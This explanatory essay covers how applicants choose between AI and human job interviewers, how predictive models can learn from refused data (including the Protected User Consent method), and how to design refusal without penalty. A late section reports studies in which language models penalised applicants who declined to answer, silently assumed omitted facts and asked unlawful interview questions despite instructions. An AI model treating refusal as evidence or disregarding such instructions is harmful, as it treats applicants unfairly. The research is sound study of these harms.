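When applicants could choose between a human and an AI interviewer, 78% chose the AI, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Surveys would suggest a much lower share. In Greenhouse's five-country survey, only 27% of job seekers picked an AI interview, even when no human interviewer was available at first.

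Convenience is probably part of the reason. The page where online applicants made their choice said that an AI interview could be scheduled "at your convenience", while a human interview depended on when a recruiter was free. Applicants were therefore also choosing between two waiting times, and we can't tell from the 78% figure how many would have chosen the AI if a human had been available just as soon. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* suggests two other possible reasons: applicants saw the AI as fairer, and they liked a more standardised interview.

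The way the firm asked may have mattered too. If online applicants didn't choose within a certain time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. At the recruitment centres, human recruiters asked. Jabarian and Henkel found that 82% of online applicants who made a choice picked the AI, compared with 69% at the centres. The two groups differed in other ways, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from who asked. Human recruiters were also easier to reach at the centres, which probably made the AI's flexible scheduling less of an advantage.

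Applicants' attitudes to AI made only a modest difference to their choice. In the choice group, 186 people answered a survey question about AI's effect on them at work. Of those who expected a positive effect, 77% had chosen the AI interviewer, compared with 65% of those who expected a negative one. An applicant can dislike where AI is heading and still choose it to be interviewed sooner.

Applicants may also have been more willing to accept Anna, the AI interviewer, because they were promised that a human would make the hiring decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, describes two studies in which applicants reacted better to an employer when a human manager reviewed an AI's rejection. Fewer people might have chosen Anna if it had also decided who got the job.

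When applicants could choose their interviewer, 22% chose a human. Among those assigned to the AI without a choice, only about 5% of interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to it. Assignment was random, so roughly 22% of this group would presumably have picked a human if allowed. Most of them seem to have gone along with the AI when it was the only way to get the job. An employer that counts only the people who walk out would miss about three-quarters of those who would rather talk to a person, although some of them may not have minded the AI much.

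### What did applicants give up by choosing a human?

If the average rates apply to her, an applicant who picks a human interviewer is about one percentage point less likely to get an offer than if she had picked the AI. This isn't a penalty compared with a process that has no AI, because her chance would have been the same 8.70%.

That holds only if the other applicants' extra offers don't reduce her own chances. At PSG they mostly didn't, because recruiters made an offer to anyone they judged good enough and client companies constantly needed staff. Suppose an employer had exactly 87 places for every 1,000 applicants, that 78% chose the AI, and that choosing it still made an offer 12% more likely. An applicant who chose a human would then see her chance of an offer fall from 8.7% to about 8.0%, a small penalty even though nobody had held her choice against her.

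The averages may also be wrong for her, because people who ask for a human may be those who do better with one. The reported totals imply that the choice group received 1,236 offers, a rate of 9.2%. If applicants had received offers at the average rate for the interviewer they chose, the group's rate would have been about 9.5%. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so there is no sign that applicants as a group used the choice to improve their prospects.

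Applicants who chose the AI were interviewed sooner but did not start work sooner. Among online applicants who were eventually hired, the median time from application to interview was about 8 hours with the AI and 12 with a human. But recruiters took a median of 6.7 days to decide after an AI interview, compared with 2.6 days after interviewing the applicant themselves. From application to first day at work, the AI route took 22 days and the human route 19, though the difference could be due to chance. The page that offered the choice mentioned only scheduling, so an applicant in a hurry might have picked the slower route.

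### When the choice becomes a signal

Jabarian and the economist Pëllumb Reshidi used the same data for *Choice as Signal*, a paper on what employers can learn from an applicant's choice of interviewer. They argue, according to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, that applicants know something about their own strengths and so pick the interviewer they think will make them look better. The choice therefore gives the employer information that the interview might not.

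Applicants in the model have more than one ability, such as language and analytical skill, and human and AI interviewers measure these with different accuracy. Strong applicants prefer the interviewer who will measure their abilities accurately, while weak applicants prefer a less accurate one because a mistake is their best chance of an offer.

Suppose 100 strong and 100 weak people apply. An accurate interviewer passes 90% of the strong applicants and 10% of the weak ones, while an inaccurate interviewer passes 70% of the strong and 30% of the weak. A good hire is worth 1 to the firm and a bad hire is worth −1.5.

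| Situation | Strong applicants hired | Weak applicants hired | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm assigns interviewers at random | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Applicants choose, firm ignores the choice | 90 | 30 | 45 |
| Firm uses the choice, applicants don't know | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Firm uses the choice, applicants know | 90 | 10 | 75 |

If the firm ignores which interviewer an applicant chose, strong applicants pick the accurate interviewer and weak ones pick the inaccurate one. Both groups do better than under random assignment, but the firm does worse because it hires ten more weak people. Jabarian and Reshidi also find that workers gain and the firm loses, with more good hires and more bad ones.

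**The firm uses applicants' choices in hiring, and applicants don't know it.** The firm infers that only weak applicants pick the inaccurate interviewer, so it rejects everyone who does and hires everyone else. In the paper, too, the firm hires much more accurately, strong applicants gain and weak ones lose. Real applicants sort themselves far less neatly than those in the example, so the actual effects would be smaller.

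**Both sides know.** Weak applicants realise that picking the inaccurate interviewer would reveal that they are weak, so they switch to the accurate one. This form of unravelling leaves them with a 10% chance, down from 20% under random assignment. Jabarian and Reshidi find that the firm and strong applicants gain slightly, while weak applicants are still worse off than they would be without a choice.

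The size of the harm therefore depends on whether the employer takes applicants' choice of interviewer into account, which applicants can't see. The harm is greatest for those who wrongly believe that the employer ignores their choice. At PSG, recruiters who handled online applications knew whether an AI had done the interview but not whether the applicant had asked for it. They couldn't have inferred much from an AI interview, because most people interviewed by the AI had been given no choice. Recruiters at the recruitment centres did know what applicants had chosen, because they had asked them.

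Jabarian and Reshidi suggest that rules to protect weaker applicants might limit how employers use personal data or require them to assign interviewers arbitrarily. If a coin toss decides whether a human or an AI interviews an applicant, the employer can't infer anything about her from which one she got. But applicants also lose the option to refuse, so someone who objects to AI on principle would have an even chance of being interviewed by one.

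In their simulations, screening that combines humans and AI gave the best overall results. Chicago Booth's summary gives no figures for this, but HCL Review's *AI Adoption as Screening Design*, a second-hand account, reports preliminary estimates of about 7% more job offers and 24% fewer dismissals and other involuntary departures. Two interviewers give the firm more information than one, especially if they are good at measuring different things. If everyone has both interviews, the employer again can't read anything into an applicant's choice, which solves the signal problem for people who don't mind AI. But again nobody can refuse the AI interview, so people who do mind are worse off.

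### Which way does the signal point?

Jabarian and Henkel found that applicants who chose the AI had lower test scores, averaging 3.14 out of 6 in English and 47.5 out of 100 in the analytical test, compared with 3.37 and 49.8 for those who chose a human. So if PSG had used the choice as evidence, it would have slightly favoured applicants who asked for a human over those who accepted the AI.

This reverses the usual worry that refusing the AI will count against applicants. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, refusal was a bad sign only because weak applicants refused more often, but at PSG they seem to have refused less often. An employer that followed the evidence there would have harmed the people who accepted the AI. Each would have lost only a little because they were the majority, and the less common choice is the stronger signal, whether favorable or unfavorable. On the English test,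 they scored about 0.05 points below the average for everyone who chose, while the smaller group who asked for a human scored about 0.18 above it.

The choice of interviewer was a weak signal in any case. It explained less than 1% of the variation in either score, and recruiters could see the scores themselves. Applicants took the test after the interview, and only about a quarter of the choice group took it, so the interview could have affected who stayed long enough to be tested. To allow for this, Jabarian and Henkel compared applicants who chose one kind of interviewer with applicants assigned that kind. After they adjusted for other differences between applicants, three of the four gaps in scores were no longer statistically significant.

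It is also unclear why weaker applicants would prefer the AI. The model predicts that they would want the less accurate interviewer, but HCL Review reports preliminary estimates in which the AI was about as accurate as humans on language and more accurate on analytical skill. Perhaps they wrongly thought the AI would be easier to impress, felt less embarrassed speaking imperfect English to a machine, or just wanted the earliest interview. The more applicants choose for reasons like these, the less an employer can infer about their ability from their choice.

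A recruiter who hasn't seen such figures may still mark down applicants who ask for a human, which would be both unfair and mistaken. If applicants learned that asking for a human made a good impression, weaker ones would start asking too, and the advantage of asking would shrink.

California's ban on retaliation protects applicants who opt out, but not those whom an employer marks down for agreeing to an AI interview. Barring employers from considering the choice at all would protect both groups, and lawmakers wouldn't need to know in advance which choice makes applicants look worse in each job market.

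### When applicants can only accept or drop out

These results all come from one firm recruiting for one kind of job in one country. According to Chicago Booth, Jabarian cautions that today's voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. PSG supplied the data but had no part in the analysis, and Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended. According to Florida State University's *FSU economics professor studying AI’s impact on hiring* (2026), the research is continuing with a grant from Microsoft and will cover what happens when competing employers rely on similar AI interviewers.

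In experiments with technology jobs, applicants responded less favorably when employers made an automated interview compulsory. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and randomly assigned the 3,296 applicants to different next steps. About 85% continued when there was no interview, compared with roughly 68% when there was a live online interview and 40% when there was an asynchronous one, in which applicants record their answers without an interviewer present. Only 94 people were in the live interview group, so the 68% figure is approximate, but the gap between the two formats is too wide to be due to chance.

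The asynchronous interview put off the most qualified applicants in particular, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete it. If strong applicants are the ones who leave, dropping out is a good sign about an applicant, as asking for a human interviewer was at PSG. The employer still loses these applicants and may never find out how good they were.

Women who dropped out may have misjudged their chances. Avery and colleagues had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool assess the completed interviews, and the AI scored women higher than the recruiters did. The share of women on its shortlists was over 10 percentage points higher. A separate experiment with more than 600 people suggested that applicants left because they thought an asynchronous interview meant more competition for the job and considered the process less fair.

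Much of this reluctance was about talking to a camera with nobody there. In some of the asynchronous groups, humans were going to evaluate the recordings, so AI can't explain the whole drop. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* comes closer to isolating people's response to AI. In an experiment with 4,562 job seekers, participation was about a quarter lower when the researchers disclosed that AI would match people with employers than when they said humans would, or didn't say who would. The experiment tested a matching service rather than an interview, but it suggests that mentioning AI is enough to deter some people.

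A live AI interview can also lose most of the applicants. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on the recruitment platform micro1, where two of the researchers work. In one, 34,493 people applied for a junior software job, and the platform invited a random group of them to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview. About 75% of those invited didn't complete it. There was no human interview of the same length for comparison, so some of them may have objected to its length rather than to the AI. At PSG, where interviews were much shorter and a full one with a recruiter took 10 to 20 minutes, far fewer people balked.

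Aka and colleagues found that education, experience, gender and CV quality together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Five months later, 23% of those who had passed the AI interview listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who had failed it and 16% of those who had never completed it. Because people who failed were nearly as likely to list a new job as people who passed, the researchers concluded that completing the interview mainly showed how keen someone was to find a job.

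An employer could reasonably prefer keen applicants, but how keen they are depends partly on how much they need the job. A software developer who likes her current job can ignore a 40-minute AI interview, while someone whose savings are running out will sit through it however much she dislikes it. If the employer offered both of them a human interviewer, it could learn which of them objected to the AI and which had only a passing interest in the job.

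## Can a predictive model be kept from using the fact of refusal?

An employer can tell its recruiters to ignore which interviewer an applicant chose, but a model that predicts who will do well in the job may still use that choice. Applicants who refused the AI interview have no score from it, and the model can learn from past records what the empty field predicts, even if nobody intended it to.

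For models that make predictions from tables of data, one method largely prevents them from using the fact of refusal, but makes their predictions somewhat less accurate. It works best when refusing means withholding one optional fact, such as a fitness score that a health insurer would like to have. It doesn't carry over to language models, which can infer something unfavorable about an applicant from "declined to answer" in their file.

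### How a model learns from an empty field

Many prediction methods need a number in every field, so the people who build models have to do something about the gaps. Suppose a health insurer knows every customer's state and insurance plan, and some customers also share a fitness score from an app. The usual ways of handling the other customers all let the model work out who they are:

- The modeller can add a column that records whether the score is missing. The model can use this flag like any other fact.
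- The modeller can fill the gaps with zeros. If no sharer has a score of zero, a zero then means that the customer withheld it.
- The modeller can fill the gaps with the average. If the shared scores average 78.3, everyone who withheld gets exactly 78.3. A decision tree, which sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions, can pick them out by asking whether the score is above 78.2 and then whether it is below 78.4.
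- Some methods accept empty fields. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, tries sending everyone with a gap down each branch and keeps whichever choice predicts better.

Deleting the records of everyone who withheld their score prevents the model from learning to use refusal during training. But the model then learns only from people who shared their scores, and the insurer still has to fill the empty field when the next customer withholds hers.

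Statisticians advise modellers to find out why data are missing before choosing how to handle the gaps. Gaps can be random, or they can depend on other facts in the records or on the missing value itself, as when unfit customers keep their fitness scores private. Filling in an average is safe only if the gaps are random.

Many modellers don't seem to check why data are missing. Chen and Cummings (2025), in *To impute or not to impute*, asked 70 machine learning researchers and engineers how they would handle two imaginary datasets with gaps. Of these, 80% did not mention investigating the cause of the gaps. In at least one of the two cases, about half would have considered a simple fix, such as filling in the average, without checking first. Six people said they fully understood all three kinds of missing data, but only one mentioned checking for them. Respondents with more years of experience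 did no better.

The imaginary datasets did not involve people refusing anything, and modellers may be more careful at work than in a 12-minute survey. Still, an employer could truthfully say that nobody designed its model to give refusers lower scores, even if the model does so.

### Predicting as if nobody had been asked

*I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) sets out what a model must do to avoid using the fact that someone withheld data. It divides the data into base features, which everyone must give, and optional features, which people may withhold. In the insurance example, the state and plan are base features and the fitness score is optional. Let *b* be a person's base features, *z* her optional feature and *Y* the outcome the model predicts, here the cost of her treatment.

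Their Availability Inference Restriction has two parts. When someone withholds *z*, the model's prediction must depend only on *b*. This isn't enough by itself, because the insurer could train a separate model on the base features of people who withheld, and that model would reflect whatever withholding reveals about them. So the restriction also limits accuracy. If *g* is the model's prediction for people who withhold, *f* is the best possible model that uses base features alone and is fitted to everyone, and *L* measures the size of an error, then:

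E[*L*(*g*(*b*), *Y*) | withheld] ≥ E[*L*(*f*(*b*), *Y*) | withheld]

The model must not predict outcomes for people who withhold information more accurately than *f* does. Leemann and colleagues reason that any extra accuracy must come from information that these people did not agree to give.

Protected User Consent (PUC) is the rule that makes the best predictions within this restriction:

- For someone who withholds *z*, predict E[*Y* | *b*], the average outcome of everyone with the same base features, whether or not they shared.
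- For someone who shares *z*, predict E[*Y* | *b*, *z*], the average outcome of people with the same base features and the same optional feature.

Leemann and colleagues prove that no model obeying the restriction has a smaller average error than PUC. They also prove that PUC is at least as accurate overall as a model that ignores the optional feature, because it makes the same predictions for people who withhold the feature and better ones for people who share it.

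In the paper's insurance example, three customers live in New South Wales and have the basic plan. Two disclose fitness scores of 87% and 92%, and their treatment costs $3,000 and $5,000. The third withholds her score, and her treatment costs $64,000. An ordinary model flexible enough to fit these records exactly will quote $64,000 to the next customer with the same state and plan who withholds a score. Under PUC, the quote is the average of all three costs, $24,000.

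This is also the price the model would have produced if the insurer had never offered the app, which is usually the right baseline for judging whether a customer has been penalized. Customers who withhold their data pay far more than those who share it, but the difference is an incentive to share, not a penalty for refusing.

The accuracy restriction would not protect her without the PUC rule. A quote of $104,000 is as far from the true cost of $64,000 as a quote of $24,000 is, so the inequality allows both. An insurer that satisfied only the accuracy restriction could still overcharge people who refuse.

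To train a model that follows PUC, the modeller adds a copy of each sharer's record with the optional field blanked:

| Record | Fitness score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First sharer | 87% | $3,000 |
| Added copy | Blank | $3,000 |
| Second sharer | 92% | $5,000 |
| Added copy | Blank | $5,000 |
| Customer who withheld | Blank | $64,000 |

The three records with a blank now represent all three customers, and their average cost is $24,000. A blank no longer predicts anything, because every customer has one record with a blank. The modeller can then train any standard model on the longer table.

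When people share some optional facts and withhold others, PUC compares them with everyone who shared at least the same facts. The number of copies doubles with each shared fact, so a record with three has eight versions, one for each combination of shown and blanked facts. To keep the table at its original size, the modeller can draw records at random, doubling a record's chance of being drawn for each shared optional fact it contains, and then blank each of those facts with a probability of one half. Leemann and colleagues prove that training on such records leads to PUC if there is enough data. For a simple model that averages similar records, their upper limit on the squared gap from PUC roughly halves when the number of records doubles, but doubles with each additional optional fact.

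### How well does it work?

Leemann and colleagues compared three models on eight real datasets. One used base features only, one was an ordinary model that filled gaps with zeros, and one followed PUC. All were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. These are some of the average predictions for cases where the optional fact was missing:

| Dataset | Optional fact | Base features only | Ordinary model | PUC |
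|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, favourable predictions | Glucose level | 60.3% | 45.2% | 61.2% |
| Reoffending, favourable predictions | Number of earlier offences | 51.2% | 32.9% | 51.3% |
| Income, relative to base model | Hours worked per week | 100% | 81.2% | 101.2% |
| House prices, relative to base model | Income in the area | 100% | 94.4% | 103.8% |

The ordinary model cut favourable predictions by 15 percentage points on the diabetes data and lowered predicted incomes by 19%. PUC removed nearly all of these penalties. Filling missing values with the average or median instead of zeros barely changed the ordinary model's penalties.

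The ordinary model's harsher predictions were also more accurate. On the diabetes data, it was wrong about 31.4% of the people whose glucose level was missing, compared with 33.8% for the model using only base features and 34.0% under PUC. An organisation that adopts PUC therefore gives up information that helps predict outcomes.

PUC was only slightly less accurate overall than the ordinary model. Across everyone in the diabetes data, the error rate was 29.3% with base features only, 27.0% under PUC and 25.8% for the ordinary model, so PUC kept about two-thirds of the benefit of having the optional data. For sharers, the error rate was almost the same under PUC (20.2%) as under the ordinary model (19.9%). On the reoffending data, PUC also reduced overall accuracy by about one percentage point.

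PUC loses more accuracy when people withhold a fact only because it would hurt them, since a blank is then more informative. In that version of the test, PUC had an error rate of 26.6% on the diabetes data, compared with 23.4% for the ordinary model. On the reoffending data, PUC's error rate was 40.9% and the ordinary model's was 36.7%.

Standard fairness rules don't solve the problem. Deleting the column that flags missing values leaves in place the zeros that stand in for those values. Requiring equal error rates for sharers and everyone else would force the model to make worse predictions for sharers, even though they gave their data to get better ones. Leemann and colleagues tested two common fairness rules on artificial data, and under both, people who withheld data still got worse predictions than their base features justified.

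PUC training can also overcorrect and favour people whose data is missing. When each decision tree was limited to four levels of questions, 80% of people whose number of earlier offences was missing got favourable predictions, compared with 66% when predictions used base features alone. An organisation therefore has to test the model it uses, because a proof about ideal models doesn't guarantee the same result for a crude one.

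The size of the penalty for real refusers is less clear, because nobody in these experiments had refused anything. In six of the eight datasets, the researchers deleted values themselves and were more likely to delete unfavourable ones. The other two had natural gaps, but one describes horses with colic and the other a water treatment plant.

Real refusers may not be worse than average. In the Philippine hiring experiment, applicants who asked for a human interviewer had slightly higher test scores. An ordinary model might therefore have learned to favour them, and PUC would have removed that advantage too.

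### Who pays for the protection?

PUC can make an insurer's predictions more accurate and still lose it money. The three customers in New South Wales cost $72,000 in total, and there are four ways to quote for them:

| Rule | Quotes for the two sharers | Quote for the customer who withholds | Total quoted | Sum of squared errors (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | $3,000 and $5,000 | $64,000 | $72,000 | 0 |
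| Base features only | $24,000 each | $24,000 | $72,000 | 2,402 |
| PUC | $3,000 and $5,000 | $24,000 | $32,000 | 1,600 |
| Same average quote for sharers and others | $3,000 and $5,000 | $4,000 | $12,000 | 3,600 |

PUC has a smaller error than using base features only, but it leaves the insurer $40,000 short. With base features only, the insurer overcharges the two sharers by exactly as much as it undercharges the other customer. Under PUC it stops overcharging the sharers, so nothing makes up for the undercharging. The proof that PUC is at least as accurate as the base model is about the size of errors, so it doesn't show that the insurer can afford to offer these quotes.

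If the insurer recovered the $40,000 from the two customers who shared their scores, they would pay $24,000 on average and lose their discount, like the monitored drivers in the earlier car insurance example. These three customers are an extreme case because one of them costs so much to insure. The shortfall would be small if many healthy people also kept their scores private, as many careful drivers did when a US car insurer offered monitoring.

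The last row of the table shows the result if the insurer goes further and treats the customer who withholds her fitness score as an average sharer, a rule called conditional statistical parity. This rule is more favorable to her than PUC, but here it predicts costs less accurately than ignoring fitness scores altogether.

Leemann and colleagues also consider customers who see both prices and share their data only if this lowers the bill. They prove that PUC then has the smallest error of any model, if the insurer always quotes E[*Y* | *b*] to people who withhold. This assumption rules out unravelling, because the insurer can't raise the price for the remaining refusers. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an insurer free to set its own prices would choose PUC, since it could reduce its error by charging refusers more.

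The assumption is realistic where the law fixes the base price. US health insurers, for example, may vary premiums only by location, age, tobacco use, plan category and whether the plan covers dependants. An employer ranking applicants has no such constraint, so it would have to bind itself, as some test-optional colleges do, and competition makes such promises hard to keep.

An insurer with a fixed base price can decide for its customers whether to use their optional data. For anyone who shares, it can calculate quotes with and without the data, then ignore the data if they would raise the bill. Leemann and colleagues show that this kind of bonus system fits PUC. Sharing can then never raise a customer's bill, though she still has to hand over the data to find out whether sharing helps.

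### When the other data reveal the refusal

PUC stops a model from learning from the empty field, but it lets the model use every base feature. Suppose the insurer also records, as a base feature, whether each customer has installed its app, and the customer who withheld her score is the only one of the three without it. The average cost for people with her base features is then her own cost, so the quote under PUC is $64,000 again.

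An employer could make the same mistake without noticing. A refuser might wait longer for her interview or have a human interviewer's name in her record. The employer should count something as a base feature only if it would have been the same had she accepted the AI interview.

Features that existed before the choice can also correlate with refusal. If nearly all older customers withheld their scores, the average for older customers would mostly reflect people who withheld. This doesn't penalise them compared with a model that never had fitness scores, which would produce the same average. Whether an insurer should use age at all is a separate question.

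A human alternative can also reveal who refused. Suppose only refusers have a human interview score. PUC lets the model use any score a person has, and compares her with everyone else who has one, all of whom refused the AI. The added copies don't prevent this, because they hide only which facts are missing. An employer could weaken the link between having a human score and refusing by also giving human interviews to some randomly chosen applicants who accepted the AI.

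PUC also does not protect people who accept. It assumes that, given someone's base and optional features, her decision to share predicts nothing more about the outcome. This may be false in hiring, because keen applicants may be more willing to sit an AI interview. A model trained on their records would then rate everyone with an AI score somewhat higher for presumed keenness.

Finally, the insurer can calculate the $24,000 average only because it knows how much the customer who withheld cost it. An employer that has turned away every refuser has no such records. If it trains its model only on people who accepted, the model will score refusers as if they were like the people who accepted, which could be too generous or too harsh.

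### Showing people what they gain by sharing

Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, designed medical prediction systems that help people judge whether sharing information is worthwhile, which PUC doesn't do. A patient can withhold facts such as her age or HIV status, and the system shows her how much more accurate its prediction is likely to be if she provides them. The system doesn't request information that wouldn't reliably improve the prediction.

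These systems must meet two conditions. Sharing a fact must improve average accuracy for the group that shares it, and a person who withholds everything must get predictions at least as accurate as those of a generic model that never used the optional facts.

Giving a model more information can make its predictions worse for some people. In an example from Joren and colleagues, a generic model makes 50 mistakes about 101 people. A model that also uses age and sex makes 24 mistakes, all about older women. The generic model made no mistakes about older women, so if they can keep using it, nobody gets a wrong prediction.

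Joren and colleagues tested their systems on six clinical datasets. The two most flexible designs had lower overall error than ordinary personalised models on all six. On the sleep apnoea data, the error rate fell from 29.1% to 24.1%, mostly because the system could choose among several models for each group of patients.

The same paper also tests guessing the facts that patients withhold. On intensive care data, guessing every patient's age and HIV status produced an error rate of 29.4%, while a generic model that used neither would have had a rate of about 21.7%. A patient who withholds facts may therefore be better off if the system doesn't guess them.

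For someone who withholds everything, the generic model follows the same principle as PUC, but it differs mainly in its training data. Joren and colleagues started with records that included the personal facts, so their models had no refusals to learn from. Once such a system is in use, the new records come from people who chose what to share. The researchers warn that retraining on these records could mislead the model, and they say correcting for this is an open problem. PUC's added copies are meant for records that already contain refusals.

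The two methods also offer different guarantees. Joren and colleagues assume that people want accurate predictions, which is reasonable for a patient who wants to know whether she is ill. They note that this assumption fails for someone whose predicted risk affects her chance of a transplant. It would also fail for most insurance customers and job applicants. A risky driver, for example, gains nothing from a more accurate estimate of her risk, and would need to see how sharing her data changes her price.

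### Models that avoid empty fields

*Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train models to avoid relying on missing values. Training minimises the model's prediction error plus α times its reliance on missing values, where reliance is the share of people whose prediction requires a value that is missing. A larger α makes the model avoid missing values more strongly.

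One example is a decision tree that diagnoses cognitive impairment. An ordinary tree begins with the result of a brain scan, which 77% of patients don't have. The new tree begins with a short cognitive test and uses the scan only for patients who did badly on the test. It never needs a result that a patient lacks, and it is almost as accurate, scoring 0.73 compared with the ordinary tree's 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

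On one credit dataset, this method cut a random forest's reliance on missing values from 65% to 6%, while the forest's score on the same scale fell from 0.773 to 0.763. But the method wasn't designed to protect people who refuse, and the model's predictions could still depend on an empty field for the remaining 6%.

The method works best when other facts show who will have a value, as the cognitive test shows who will have a scan. Stempfle and colleagues acknowledge that it can perform poorly when people withhold a value because of what that value is. In a test with artificial gaps of this kind, a simple version of the method performed only slightly worse than it did with more predictable gaps. Refusal still makes the trade-off harder, because a model can avoid an often-withheld fact by not using it for anyone, and then the people who shared it get no benefit.

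### Language models that read "I do not want to answer"

None of these methods covers a language model that reads applicants' files. The employer usually hasn't trained the model on its own past applicants, so there are no training records to copy and blank. How the model treats a refusal depends on its general training and the employer's instructions.

Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, tested how language models treat applicants who decline to answer a question. They gave five models sets of three applicants with the same name, gender, race and qualifications. One applicant said they had a disability, one said they did not, and one said "I do not want to answer." The models had to choose one of the three for a job in each of 16 occupations.

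All five models most often chose the applicant who reported no disability. Llama 3.2 and Mistral chose applicants who declined to answer more often than those who reported a disability. This could be a simple guess about the hidden answer, since someone who declines may or may not have a disability. GPT-4o-mini least often chose applicants who declined. A guess can't easily explain that, because even if everyone who declined had a disability, they would only be as unfavorable a choice as applicants who reported one. The model may have penalized the refusal itself, as people did in experiments on withholding personal information, or it may have favored applicants who answered openly.

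The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the models had to choose between applicants who differed in nothing else. The five models are also small and old by the standards of 2026, so newer ones may behave differently. And the applicants declined to answer a question about disability, which isn't the same as refusing an AI interview.

Language models can also mistake missing information for evidence of absence. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu et al., 2026) tested three models on facts that did not appear in a record. The right answer was that the fact was absent if the record was complete, and "unknown" if it was incomplete. Without special instructions, the models treated the fact as absent in 37% to 76% of the cases where they should have answered "unknown". A hiring model that did this might conclude that an applicant who left out her social media profile doesn't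 have one.

Instructions helped, but they often replaced one error with another. When the researchers explained the rule to one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, it still wrongly treated 27% of the unknown facts as absent. Telling it to prefer "unknown" when in doubt cut this to 13%, but it then answered "unknown" in 31% of cases with a complete record, up from 13%.

Language models may also guess missing information, much as a modeller replaces a missing value with an average. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which language models silently assumed a value for an omitted fact 41.1% of the time. A recruiter who saw only the model's conclusion wouldn't know that it was based on something the applicant never said.

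An employer could tell the model to ignore refusals. The closest evidence suggests this would help, but not reliably. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) had 18 language models choose interview questions from a list that included some that US law treats as unlawful. Instructing the models to obey the law reduced the number of unlawful questions but did not eliminate them, and violations rose sharply when the context put more pressure on the models. Ignoring a refusal may be even harder, because the model has to disregard something it has already read.

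Such an instruction also conflicts with what some people want from a capable model. In one task from *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional judgement, a candidate for a senior engineering job has three good references, but two people at her current company haven't replied. To pass, the model must treat their silence "as signal, not missing data" and recommend waiting. That is sensible when the silent people are colleagues who know the candidate's work. But training a model to read silence this way may also make it more suspicious of applicants who decline to answer.

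It is safer not to tell the model about the refusal. The employer can remove the question and the words "I do not want to answer" from the file before the model reads it. It should also have the model assess each applicant separately, because a missing answer is easy to notice next to other applicants' answers. It can check whether the refusal was affecting the results by comparing the model's scores for the same files with and without those words.

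## How can an institution design a refusal without penalty and check that it works?

An institution that wants refusal to carry no penalty needs several measures together, and a way to test them, because each can fail unnoticed. For example, deleting "I do not want to answer" from an applicant's file protects her from one kind of suspicion, but she may still wait three weeks for a human interviewer or get one with no power to hire her.

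### An equal alternative

People who refuse AI processing are often penalized with a human alternative that is worse than the AI. To prevent this, the institution has to match the two in time, price and authority. An employer, for example, can offer AI and human interviews in the same week and cover the same topics in both. Matching authority means that the person who deals with the refuser can settle the matter, unlike a bank clerk who can only read out the AI's decision.

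Job seekers seem to care a great deal about whether a human makes the final decision. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 US job seekers pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which they would rather face. Leaving the final decision to a human raised the chance that they picked a system by about 27 percentage points, roughly as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. The option of a human evaluation from the start added 13 points. They valued that option about equally whether the system made few errors or many, so an employer shouldn't expect a more accurate AI to make it unnecessary. However, the choices were hypothetical, and people might choose differently when applying for a real job.

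Spain's new customer service law, published in the state gazette (BOE, 2025), sets specific duties on price and on access to someone with authority. Phoning a company may cost no more than an ordinary call, and the company may not make money from customer service at its customers' expense. A dissatisfied caller can ask for a supervisor during the same call. If the transfer would take three minutes or more, the company may call back instead, but must do so on the same working day.

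An institution can match two routes in all these ways and still give their results different weight. At PSG, the Philippine recruitment firm, Jabarian and Henkel found that recruiters gave less weight to an interview when the AI had conducted it. After adjustment for other differences, the same improvement in interview score raised the chance of an offer by 10 percentage points if the recruiter had done the interview and by about 7 if the AI had. An applicant who interviews badly but tests well would therefore have a lower chance of an offer if she asked for a human, although nobody meant to penalise her.

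### Refusing as easily as accepting

The cookie experiments showed that one extra screen can stop most people from refusing. An institution can avoid this by putting both options on the same screen, or by having staff offer both in the same tone. Spain's law requires phone menus and chatbots to offer a person in the main menu from the start and at any later point in the conversation. This helps a customer who doesn't want a human until the AI has misunderstood her twice.

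This measure fails if the button works but nobody answers. A company could report excellent waiting times by having a bot pick up every call within a second. Under the Spanish law, a call counts as answered only once the customer can explain why she is phoning and ask for a person. The law also prohibits companies from hanging up on callers because they have waited too long, as Britain's tax authority did.

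### No questions about reasons

The refusal form should have no box for reasons. People who refuse on principle protect others who refuse, because a recruiter can't tell who refused for which reason, and asking for reasons removes that protection. Even an optional box is risky, because a recruiter may start to wonder about the people who leave it blank.

Some people refuse because of a disability, and the interviewer may need to know what adjustments to make. An employer can find this out by asking every applicant about adjustments, whichever interviewer they choose. If it also wants to learn why people refuse, it can survey applicants anonymously after making its decisions.

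### Keeping the refusal from whoever decides

A recruiter who doesn't know about a refusal can't hold it against the candidate, so one person should book the interviews and another should make the decision. Aka and colleagues used a similar separation in an experiment on the recruitment platform micro1. They randomly divided 1,108 candidates who had completed an AI interview into two groups, and only one group's recruiters saw the AI's report. No recruiter handled candidates from both groups. The hiring manager who met the shortlisted candidates received a calendar invitation and a CV, and didn't know what the report contained or which group a candidate belonged to.

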